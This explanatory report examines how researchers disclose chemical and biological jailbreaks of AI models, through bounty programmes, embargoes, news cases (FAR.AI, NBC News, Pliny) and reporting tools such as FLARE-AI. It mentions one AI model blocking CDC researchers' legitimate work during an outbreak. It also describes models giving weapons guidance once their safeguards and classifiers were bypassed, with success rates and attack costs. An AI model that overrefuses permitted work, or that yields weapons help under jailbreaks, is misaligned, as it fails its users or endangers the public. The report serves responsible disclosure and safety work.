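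The repair also did not change the AI design tools. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued for building protections into those tools. That would be difficult for tools people have already downloaded.

### Who gets the sensitive data

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) reports that, before publishing, the research team asked government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts how much to release. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. The team published the paper but placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

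IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and, at the top, critical software. A researcher who wants access applies to IBBIS, stating her identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves it, she signs a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms and then receives the data.

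Under the scheme, IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk subsides, and a trusted successor can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently. Microsoft believes the scheme is the first tiered-access system that a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed to manage an information hazard.

This scheme also uses NDAs, but for a narrower purpose than the bounties do. An IBBIS user promises not to pass on the dangerous data, but anyone can read in *Science* that the screening failed, how often it failed and how much the repair improved it. A jailbreak programme could copy this by publishing the dates and severity of each finding and keeping the prompts and answers in a controlled archive, which safeguard researchers from outside the company could apply to see.

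In this precedent, the finders helped build the repair, the companies cooperated, and Microsoft could pay for an archive. A lone tester whose report a developer has rejected has none of these advantages. Microsoft also described the scheme within days of the paper's release, too early to know whether applicants would find the committee quick or fair.

### What developers publish about biological tests

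Someone who reads that a model has been jailbroken also needs to know what it can do without its safeguards. Developers test this and publish some of the results in model reports (also called system cards). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for these reports, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

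STREAM's 28 criteria cover what threat a test is relevant to, how the developer built and graded the test and prompted the model, how the model and people each performed, and what the developer concluded. An assessor gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Assessors judge only the reporting, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test honestly.

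McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to include at least one example question and answer from each test in their reports, but let them black out the dangerous parts as long as the reader can still see how difficult the question is. A developer can withhold other sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the report.

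Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, consolidated the standard's criteria into 23 and applied them to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly or fully satisfied each of 16 criteria, but none satisfied the remaining seven. In particular, no report gave an example question, full details of how the developer prompted the model, or a concrete result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

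These results are more a baseline than a judgment of the companies, because all three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues had helped write it. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Still, the missing example questions suggest that the companies withheld more than safety required, since a partly redacted question would have met the criterion.

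STREAM's first version covers fixed sets of questions and leaves out red-teaming, so it does not tell a developer how to report a jailbreak. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* comes closer, recommending that developers report in a standard form how easily people can bypass a safeguard and how the model performs when they do, and that they explain how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. STREAM's rule on withheld details would suit these jailbreak reports well. An independent biologist could read the dangerous answers and confirm the finding's severity, and the developer could publish that confirmation without the answers.

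### An embargo in figures

There seems to be no published measurement of how often malicious people rediscover biological jailbreaks. The figures in this example are invented to show what the choice depends on.

Suppose a tester finds a prompt that works on models from two developers, A and B. Malicious people rediscover it at a constant rate *r* of 5 per cent a month, so the chance that at least one of them has found it after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*rt*). This is 4.9 per cent after one month and 45 per cent after twelve. Suppose also that each developer needs a month to block the prompt after learning of it, and that if the tester publishes the prompt, malicious people have it the same day.

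The table gives the chance, over the first year, that a malicious person has the prompt while each model is still vulnerable.

| The tester's choice | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the prompt at once | 100%, for one month | 100%, for one month |
| Tell A, then publish after a month | 4.9% | 100%, for one month |
| Tell A and never publish | 4.9% | 45%, and still rising |
| Tell A and B, then publish after a month or never | 4.9% | 4.9% |

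Most of the benefit comes from telling developer B. Once both developers know and have blocked the prompt, publication makes no difference in this model. An embargo that covers only the other developer is nearly as bad for B as immediate publication, because B learns of the flaw when its attackers do.

The percentages do not show how long the danger lasts. If only A is ever told, the expected time that a malicious person has a working prompt for B's model over a period *t* is *t* − (1 − e^(−*rt*))/*r*, or about three months in the first year. Immediate publication exposes B for one month. By this measure, silence becomes worse for B's users than immediate publication once about 6.7 months have passed.

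That comparison makes publication look better than it is, because a published prompt is available to every malicious person, while someone who rediscovers it may be the only malicious person who has it. The comparison also depends heavily on the invented rediscovery rate. If the rate is 1 per cent a month, a year of silence exposes B for an expected 0.7 months, and silence looks better than publication. People who disagree about embargoes may simply be assuming different rates.

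The model omits a good deal more:

- The rate is probably not constant. The news that a jailbreak exists may send more people looking for it. If an announcement on the first day doubled the rate to 10 per cent, the chance of rediscovery during a one-month embargo would rise from 4.9 to 9.5 per cent.
- A well-meaning person might rediscover the prompt and tell B, which would make silence less dangerous than the table suggests.
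- Fixes are rarely complete, so publishing the prompt afterwards still carries some risk.
- A person with a working prompt does not have a weapon. He may get wrong answers or fail in the laboratory, so these figures are not chances of an attack.
- Publication has no benefits in the model. In practice it may help researchers to build better safeguards, or push a slow developer to act.

Even so, judging by this example, the Frontier Model Forum's suggested limit of twelve months seems long for a jailbreak that also works on other developers' models, unless someone warns those developers much earlier.

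### Do the arguments for openness require the details?

Accountability is probably the best reason to publish something. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that concealed evidence of danger, such as Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An AI company may be tempted to do the same, but outsiders can judge its conduct without seeing the prompt. SecureBio has published reports on some of its pre-release assessments independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. This suggests that evaluators can hold developers to account without releasing anything very dangerous.

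Replicating a finding requires more detail, and a case involving botulinum toxin shows why replication matters. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They asked to withhold its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. According to Lewis and colleagues, withholding the sequence also severely limited how many groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, so the secrecy had delayed the discovery that it was less dangerous than it seemed.

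A developer could make the same kind of mistake with a jailbreak by treating fluent but wrong answers as a serious hazard, or the opposite mistake by dismissing answers that would alarm a specialist. In either case, a few qualified people need to see the evidence, and a controlled archive would let them. The botulinum case is a good argument against letting one group hold all the information, but a much weaker argument for putting it online.

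The argument that publication pushes developers to fix flaws comes from software, where fixed deadlines appear to work well. The DNA companies repaired their screening without a public deadline, although they took ten months and had help from Microsoft's scientists. A lone tester has less influence and may need a deadline more. She could set a date on which she will announce that the jailbreak exists and is still unfixed. The announcement would embarrass the developer without revealing the prompt, but it would also tell attackers that the model is vulnerable, so the deadline works best if the developer responds before it passes.

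### Do the arguments for secrecy justify silence?

A tester who is unsure whether to publish a prompt has a strong reason to wait, because she can publish it later but cannot take it back once it is out. Lewis and colleagues agree that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. The same reasoning does not support keeping the flaw from other developers, because if an attacker finds the prompt while they are unaware of it, the harm he does may be just as irreversible.

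Supporters of secrecy also point out that publishing too much can do far more harm than publishing too little. Publishing too little slows some research, while publishing too much could, at worst, contribute to a pandemic. The strength of this argument depends on the biology. Lewis and colleagues compare botulinum toxin with a 2001 experiment in which Australian researchers found that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Smallpox is a related virus, so the worst case was a vaccine-resistant smallpox, which they regard as a threat to civilisation. A toxin cannot spread from person to person, and they think its worst case is closer to a new weapon of terror. They would therefore demand better reasons for disclosing the mousepox result than the toxin.

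Bounty rules could make the same distinction by keeping answers about agents that spread between people in the archive indefinitely and having a committee review answers about toxins after a few years. But secrecy may not be the safer choice even when the worst case is extreme. Some experts thought the mousepox paper had helped, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

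The remaining argument is that one person's misjudgment can make a dangerous finding public. Suppose forty people know a prompt, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the risk and posting it. The chance that at least one will post it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent (again with invented figures). Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the person who most underestimates the danger tends to decide for everyone. A tester who believes that publication is safe should therefore give some weight to the silence of others who have the same information and were free to speak.

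This is a good reason to limit how many people see a prompt, and to ask for a second opinion before publishing one. The same reason applies to private warnings, since every extra recipient might leak the prompt. But if telling developer B adds a 1 per cent chance of a leak, and there is a 45 per cent chance that someone else will rediscover the prompt if B isn't told for a year, the warning is easily worth the risk.

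## Findings reported outside a bounty programme

A tester who decides to warn several developers still has to find someone at each company who will read the warning. If OpenAI and Anthropic have rejected her from their bounties, or she won't sign the NDA, she has to use channels that the companies mostly built for other purposes. Since 2025, several people have tried to report chemical and biological jailbreaks this way, with mixed results.

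### The channels open to an outsider

The easiest way to report a finding is the feedback button under a model's answer. In Google's products, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could give an answer a thumbs-down and pick a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", or fill in a legal form explaining why the content was unlawful in their country. Google does not acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it warns people who use the form that it may take no action. Neither tool lets the user describe the jailbreak method.

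In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

In later tests, Grok models resisted the same jailbreak much better. xAI may have acted on his report without answering it, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. A silent fix protects the public as well as an acknowledged one does, but it leaves the researcher unsure whether it is safe to publish anything and whether to try reaching the company another way.

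Personal contacts work better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they know on the relevant teams to get their findings noticed. Even then, developers set their own timetable and make no commitments. A researcher without such contacts would have to guess which employee to approach, and might send hazardous text to someone with no secure way to store it.

Since 22 May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people find "on public platforms or forums, such as social media". Taken literally, that wording excludes a jailbreak that a researcher has discovered and kept secret, although the form on Anthropic's later help page seems to be open to her. Neither the 2025 wording nor the help page covers a jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons.

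Some people report findings through an intermediary. David Kuszmar, a security researcher, found a jailbreak that got ChatGPT to give instructions on weapons, among other things, but could not reach anyone at OpenAI to report it. According to Digitpatrox, someone referred him to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, but he had misgivings about filing such sensitive material there. He tried two US government agencies before he reached the company through CERT/CC's reporting platform. CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak and published a note in January 2025. In its tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating the usage policy but still answered it. SC Media reported that OpenAI told CERT/CC that developing its models safely was very important to it.

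### FAR.AI and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards against help with CBRN weapons. Soon afterwards, Gleave announced that FAR.AI had bypassed them in a six-hour test. In his statement, reproduced in thezvi's newsletter post *Claude 4 You*, he said that a simple, repeatable trick defeated the filter on prompts and that the filter on answers caused little trouble. He did not disclose the trick. The example FAR.AI publicised concerned a chemical weapon.

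Whether this was a failure depends on what the safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says they targeted universal jailbreaks that could extract long chains of CBRN information, and did not aim to block single facts anyone could look up. By that description, detailed help with a chemical weapon seems to be in scope. But a footnote to the announcement limited the claim to biology, as did Anthropic's invitation, issued the same day, to report public jailbreaks. FAR.AI later acknowledged that it had missed the footnote.

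After roughly 40 hours of work, FAR.AI then found a general method that also worked for biology and reported it, and Anthropic patched it. FAR.AI's first announcement had claimed more than its example showed, but its broader point, that the new safeguards had missed a universal jailbreak, turned out to be right.

Anthropic was partly to blame for the confusion. *Smokey, this is not 'Nam, or already over the red line*, an essay on these thresholds, criticises AI companies for announcing red lines for CBRN weapons and then leaving out chemical weapons. Anthropic may have good reasons to put biology first, since a chemical weapon cannot spread from person to person. But people who read "CBRN" will reasonably assume that it includes chemical weapons.

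### NBC News and four OpenAI models

In August 2025 OpenAI publicly invited people to submit vulnerabilities, and NBC News sent it a jailbreak. NBC News published its results that October but withheld the prompt, because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the vulnerability in several of the models. *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (NBC News, 2025) reports that the prompt produced hundreds of answers about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The results varied widely between models.

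| Model | How often the jailbreak worked | How people could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 93% | As an option in ChatGPT |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% | In ChatGPT, after reaching a usage limit |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 97.2% (243 of 250 attempts) | By downloading them |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 attempts | As ChatGPT's main model |

If each attempt is independent, twenty refusals are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a jailbreak that works up to 14 per cent of the time. GPT-5's resistance also gave limited protection, because ChatGPT moved free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours. An attacker could keep sending messages until they reached the weaker model.

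An OpenAI spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm violates the company's usage policies, that the company constantly refines its models, and that it holds events such as the vulnerability challenges to reduce the risk. These statements leave unclear whether OpenAI had fixed the jailbreak or planned to.

NBC News asked an expert to review some of the answers it obtained, which most people who announce jailbreaks do not do. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten answers from gpt-oss-120b about biological weapons. She found that individual steps often seemed correct, but that they appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set. That detail is easily lost when other outlets repeat a story. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) opens by describing a chatbot turned into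 "a weapons instructor".

No fix can reach the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. Discussing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI warns in *Security Stress Test* that a prompt that defeats a downloadable model can keep working indefinitely once shared. This is a reason to withhold the prompt, but it also means that a rule allowing publication only after a fix would never allow it for these models. NBC News avoided this problem by publishing the success rates instead of the prompt.

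### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, claimed on X to have "liberated" it. Pliny withheld less than FAR.AI or NBC News had, posting screenshots of answers on cyber security, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model).

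According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. It also said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only general information already public, and that a wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

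The point about which model wrote the answers is plausible, because Fable 5 automatically passes sensitive questions to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and a user could easily miss the switch. The point about public information is harder to assess without a biologist or chemist independent of Anthropic who has read the full answers. The usage review is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Anthropic could find only what its own monitoring and staff recognised as dangerous. The topics reported from Pliny's post did not include biology, so the post would not show that Fable 5's biological safeguards had failed even if every claim in it were true.

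Three days after the release, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone in response to a US government directive. The evidence suggests that the cause was something other than Pliny's posts, which Hall blames. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said the government had described a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. Anthropic also showed the White House's report to Katie Moussouris, who said it involved IT experts asking Fable to help find and patch bugs, according to a journalist's account that Willison quotes. That is very different from what Pliny's screenshots show. Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report, but she said it wasn't paying her.

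### How far public jailbreaks spread, and how long they last

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how fast a posted jailbreak spreads. A useful study would track how many people copy a prompt in the first hours and days, and how many of them use it for harm. The available evidence is about whether jailbreaks work on several models and keep working.

How well jailbreaks transfer between models varies sharply. NBC News tried its prompt on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, and all of them refused to answer its questions about weapons. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two other jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services. Barton-Cooper tried his prompt on 23 models from seven developers. It worked at least 84 per cent of the time on the nine most vulnerable, and never on the newer Claude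 models. We can't estimate a typical transfer rate from these cases, because people are more likely to announce a jailbreak that works everywhere than one that works on a single model.

The evidence that old methods remain useful is clearer. The suspension cut short Hall's test of known jailbreaks on Fable 5, so his count of 11 that still worked is a minimum. Hall doesn't report how many he tried, so his count doesn't show what share of known jailbreaks Anthropic had blocked.

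In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models on several hundred thousand prompts, using attacks it assembled automatically from known techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

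Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. This suggests that fixing one posted prompt achieves little if its parts still work in other combinations. The costs exclude the work of building FAR.AI's tools, so a real attacker starting from nothing would pay more. But FAR.AI assumed an attacker with little skill, and says that for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

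The large differences between models also suggest that repair depends mostly on effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies reports that a model's general capability is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so capability statistically accounts for about a tenth of the variation). If so, developers can't expect the next model to be safer just because it is more capable. Cisco researchers tried to get information about biological weapons from 15 models within five conversational turns, and succeeded between 8 and 88 per cent of the time depending on the model, according to The Next Web.

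None of the four cases shows how many days a developer took to fix a reported jailbreak. Such a figure would also be hard to interpret, because repairs are often partial. If a developer cuts a prompt's success rate from 93 to 10 per cent, a user who tries ten times still has a 65 per cent chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The repair still helps, because repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice the user and close the account.

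### Why people post

People who post jailbreaks publicly often get more attention from the developer than people who report them privately. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI and got an automated reply. Pliny posted on X, and Anthropic examined the examples, reviewed its recent traffic and answered the press. These are different companies, so xAI might have ignored a public post too, and Anthropic might have answered a private report. But a researcher who hears about both cases could easily conclude that posting works better.

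Credit is another reason to report findings outside a bounty programme. Pliny's reputation rests on public jailbreaks, whereas participants in Anthropic's biological programme are allowed to say little more than that they take part. Security companies also benefit from the publicity. In *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, a press release carried by CIO Influence, the Seoul AI security firm AIM Intelligence announced that it had got instructions for biological and chemical weapons from that model in February 2026. The claim may well be true, but the firm sells protection against such attacks, and no independent check of the answers seems to have been published.

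Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some researchers publish to retaliate or to force a quick fix. They warn that this can happen when a vendor makes legal threats or breaks its promises, and cite an independent researcher who recently disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities. They also argue that the NDAs make jailbreakers choose between staying silent indefinitely and posting on X, and that many choose to post.

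A finder can announce a result but withhold the prompt, as FAR.AI and NBC News both did. Readers then have to trust the finder because the claim is harder to check, which gives people who want to be believed a reason to reveal too much. An independent reviewer can help, as Batalis did for NBC News. A biologist at SecureBio likewise read some of the answers Barton-Cooper had obtained and found extensive usable detail, despite some gaps and errors.

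Public cases also distort how strong safeguards appear. People who fail to jailbreak a model rarely post about it, so outsiders see the successes but don't know how many attempts were made.

### Does fear of liability keep developers silent?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may have a reason to leave reports unanswered. If a company acknowledges a jailbreak that an attacker later uses, the victims could cite the report to show that the company knew of the danger and did too little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could deter developers from documenting risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

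In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start.

This is good evidence that at least one developer worries about liability, but it doesn't show that the worry makes anyone ignore reports. The scholars were writing about records a company creates itself, but a report from outside is already a record, and the sender has a copy. Ignoring it might look worse in court than replying promptly.

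Fear of liability alone also doesn't easily explain how OpenAI and Anthropic behave. OpenAI supported the bill, yet it pays up to $50,000 for reports of biological jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could answer that OpenAI's NDA keeps those reports confidential. That answer works less well for Anthropic, which has an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks.

A company might also be slow to act on a report because it doesn't want to refuse legitimate users. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, while executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That concern has some basis, since Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during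 a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves mention understaffed safety teams and disorganisation as possible causes of xAI's silence. These seem at least as likely as a legal strategy, and an outsider who receives only an automated reply cannot tell which is the cause. Internal documents disclosed in a lawsuit might show which it was.

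## Passing findings to other developers and to governments

When a developer fixes a reported flaw, it protects only its own models. If the jailbreak transfers, it still works on other companies' models until someone warns those companies or they find it themselves. Usually the researcher has to warn them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

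Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Biological jailbreaks raise a bigger problem than the time this takes, because most companies have no form that accepts them and every extra recipient needs a safe way to receive them.

Instead of the researcher, the first developer might pass the finding to its competitors, an independent body might distribute it, or a government might step in. People have tried all three since 2025, though mostly with findings unrelated to biology.

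### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most capable AI models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information covered: flaws, including jailbreaks; threats, such as groups trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons. A biological jailbreak belongs in the first category, and the model's answers arguably belong in the third.

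The Forum had already tried something similar on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing tests, and generating artificial training data to close a known gap. So if Anthropic shared a jailbreak, Google could test it on Gemini and train a classifier on it. These limits presumably make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve sharing with a rival.

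Outsiders know very little about how much the members have shared. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, mentions "jailbreak repositories", which suggests that members share collections of jailbreaks as well as single prompts. The members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cyber security prompts that could have good or bad uses. In May the Forum added that the first year of sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It has published no figures on how many jailbreaks members shared, how many concerned biology, or how long warnings took to arrive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. A yearly count would give attackers almost no information, so members could publish one and still keep the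 jailbreaks themselves secret.

The agreement could partly make up for the bounties' NDAs. A tester in Anthropic's biological programme is apparently not allowed to warn Google about a jailbreak that also works on Gemini, but Anthropic's public terms let the company share whatever she submits. Anthropic could therefore send her prompt to Google through the Forum without asking her. Because the agreement is voluntary, she cannot count on Anthropic to share it, and Anthropic has not promised to tell her whether it has.

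The other weakness is that the Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, and was still working on this in May 2026.

Sharing among competitors also raises legal questions, because antitrust law restricts what they may agree among themselves. The Forum says that it built its system to comply with that law. But in June 2026 its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If a company's lawyers are unsure, they will probably advise it to share less.

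### What FLARE-AI's designers found

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a website where anyone can write one report about an AI flaw and send it to several organisations. Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026 as an open-source demonstration.

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and incidents. Four belonged to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The other eight came from security bodies such as CERT/CC, public databases of AI incidents, the bounty company 0DIN, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They found five recurring problems, and FLARE-AI has a feature to deal with each.

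| Problem | Example from the survey | FLARE-AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can't find the right channel | Many did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | A list of 15 reporting systems, with advice on when to use each |
| Systems accept and classify different things | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, and its bounty accepts three | It accepts every kind of flaw and sorts them afterwards |
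| Forms collect too much or too little | OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while that of MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53 | Six required fields and up to 30 in all |
| Reports stay with whoever receives them | Researchers had to fill in several overlapping forms for one flaw | One report for many recipients |
| Few systems give advice on material that is illegal to possess | One of the 12 had guidance on child sexual abuse material | It refuses such material and points to the authorities |

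Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, including three of the four that belong to developers. A system counted if its owner had a process, even if nobody used it, so the figure doesn't measure how often reports were shared. Three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, which matters to someone who broke a usage policy to find a jailbreak. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the finder has gone public or is about to, because it affects how quickly they must act. Of the 12 systems, only those run by CERT/CC and Google asked finders for this information.

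The survey covers general security and incident forms, so it doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic does with a transferable jailbreak from a biological bounty. Longpre and colleagues examined most of the forms in summer 2025, and some of the arrangements have changed since.

A consultation between June and August 2025 involved 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for companies that develop or host AI, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Others came from incident databases, bounty platforms and security agencies. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

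People who find flaws warned that a long form would discourage them from reporting. People who receive reports wanted details that most forms leave out, such as the exact version of the model and whether the finder reached it through an app or another company's product. The designers compromised by requiring little information and showing further questions only where they apply.

Thorn, a child-safety organisation, took part in the consultation. No organisation on the list specialises in biosecurity, although RAND and the Frontier Model Forum do some work on it. This may be why the form has a special procedure for images of child abuse but no opening question about weapons.

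### How a report moves through FLARE-AI

Suppose the tester with the transferable biological jailbreak has signed no NDA and decides to use FLARE-AI. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answers yes to the last, the form displays advice and ends. Otherwise, her first two answers determine the report's type: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would presumably count as a vulnerability.

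She then selects the affected models, and the form shows her the usage policies that may apply to them. She describes the flaw and its likely effects, and rates its severity separately for individuals and for society. The academics asked for separate ratings because some flaws look minor to any one user but serious across a whole population. Separate ratings also suit biology, since a jailbreak that has hurt no one so far may still be a grave risk to the public. Because she said someone could misuse the flaw, she also gets questions about what an attacker would want and what access they would need. Finally, she can add steps for reproducing the result, attach files and state when she plans to publish.

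A FLARE-AI user can download the finished report without sending it to anyone. By default, the software keeps no copy and does not require users to identify themselves. If the user wants to send the report, the software suggests developers, security bodies and databases that match its contents, and the user chooses which to send it to.

Wide distribution is the main benefit of sharing reports of most flaws, but it is also the main danger for a biological jailbreak, because some of the suggested recipients run public databases. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give databases only public information and developers the full technical details. But those controls only work if people put the dangerous parts in the right place, and a tester in a hurry could easily paste a working prompt into the general description. The form could add a fourth opening question about whether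 the flaw involves chemical or biological weapons and, if it does, turn off attachments and remove public databases from the list of recipients. Adding the question should not be hard, since the code is open.

Zhu and colleagues explain that, at launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and that choosing any other recipient just added it to a list. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had advised on the design, but this did not mean they had agreed to accept reports. A tester who selected all three would still have to check whether any of them had received the report.

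Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one connection that seems firm, between FLARE-AI and VINCE, the online system CERT/CC uses to coordinate the handling of software flaws. Experts at CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security review incoming reports and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers. They can also assign the flaw a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and publish a note about it.

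This may be FLARE-AI's most useful feature for jailbreaks, because the report reaches a person with authority and contacts. CERT/CC has handled jailbreaks before, including the one that David Kuszmar could not get to OpenAI. For biology, however, its security experts would need help judging the model's answers, and a published note would have to leave out much more than a software note does.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker fixes. They list that as future work.

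### Who would hold the dangerous text?

FLARE-AI delivers reports, but its operators do not check them, follow up with companies that don't reply, or set publication dates. The 34-author paper that Longpre and Appel presented in 2025 had proposed a coordination centre to get reports to everyone a flaw affects. FLARE-AI provides some of the infrastructure for such a centre but leaves coordination to bodies like CERT/CC.

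Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a separate clearing house for AI. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade each report against a standard that all the leading developers had helped to write. Outside specialists would confirm the serious ones. The clearing house would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish with credit and pay them from a fund to which the developers contribute. It would also release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

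Telling all the developers at once removes most of the danger of telling only one, as the embargo calculation showed. It also creates a new dispute over whether the slowest developer can delay publication, because they will not all finish their repairs on the same day.

All of these arrangements require somebody to keep hazardous prompts and answers, and they spread the risk differently. Under the Forum's agreement, only the developers have this material, which adds little danger because a company with its own unguarded model can already produce similar answers. But the public then has to trust these companies to act on what they learn and to be honest about it.

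FLARE-AI keeps no copies of the reports it delivers. One benefit is that this avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws, which Longpre and colleagues worry would attract thieves. But a report sent to six recipients is held in six places, and FLARE-AI will deliver some reports by email. A report is then only as secure as the most careless recipient keeps it.

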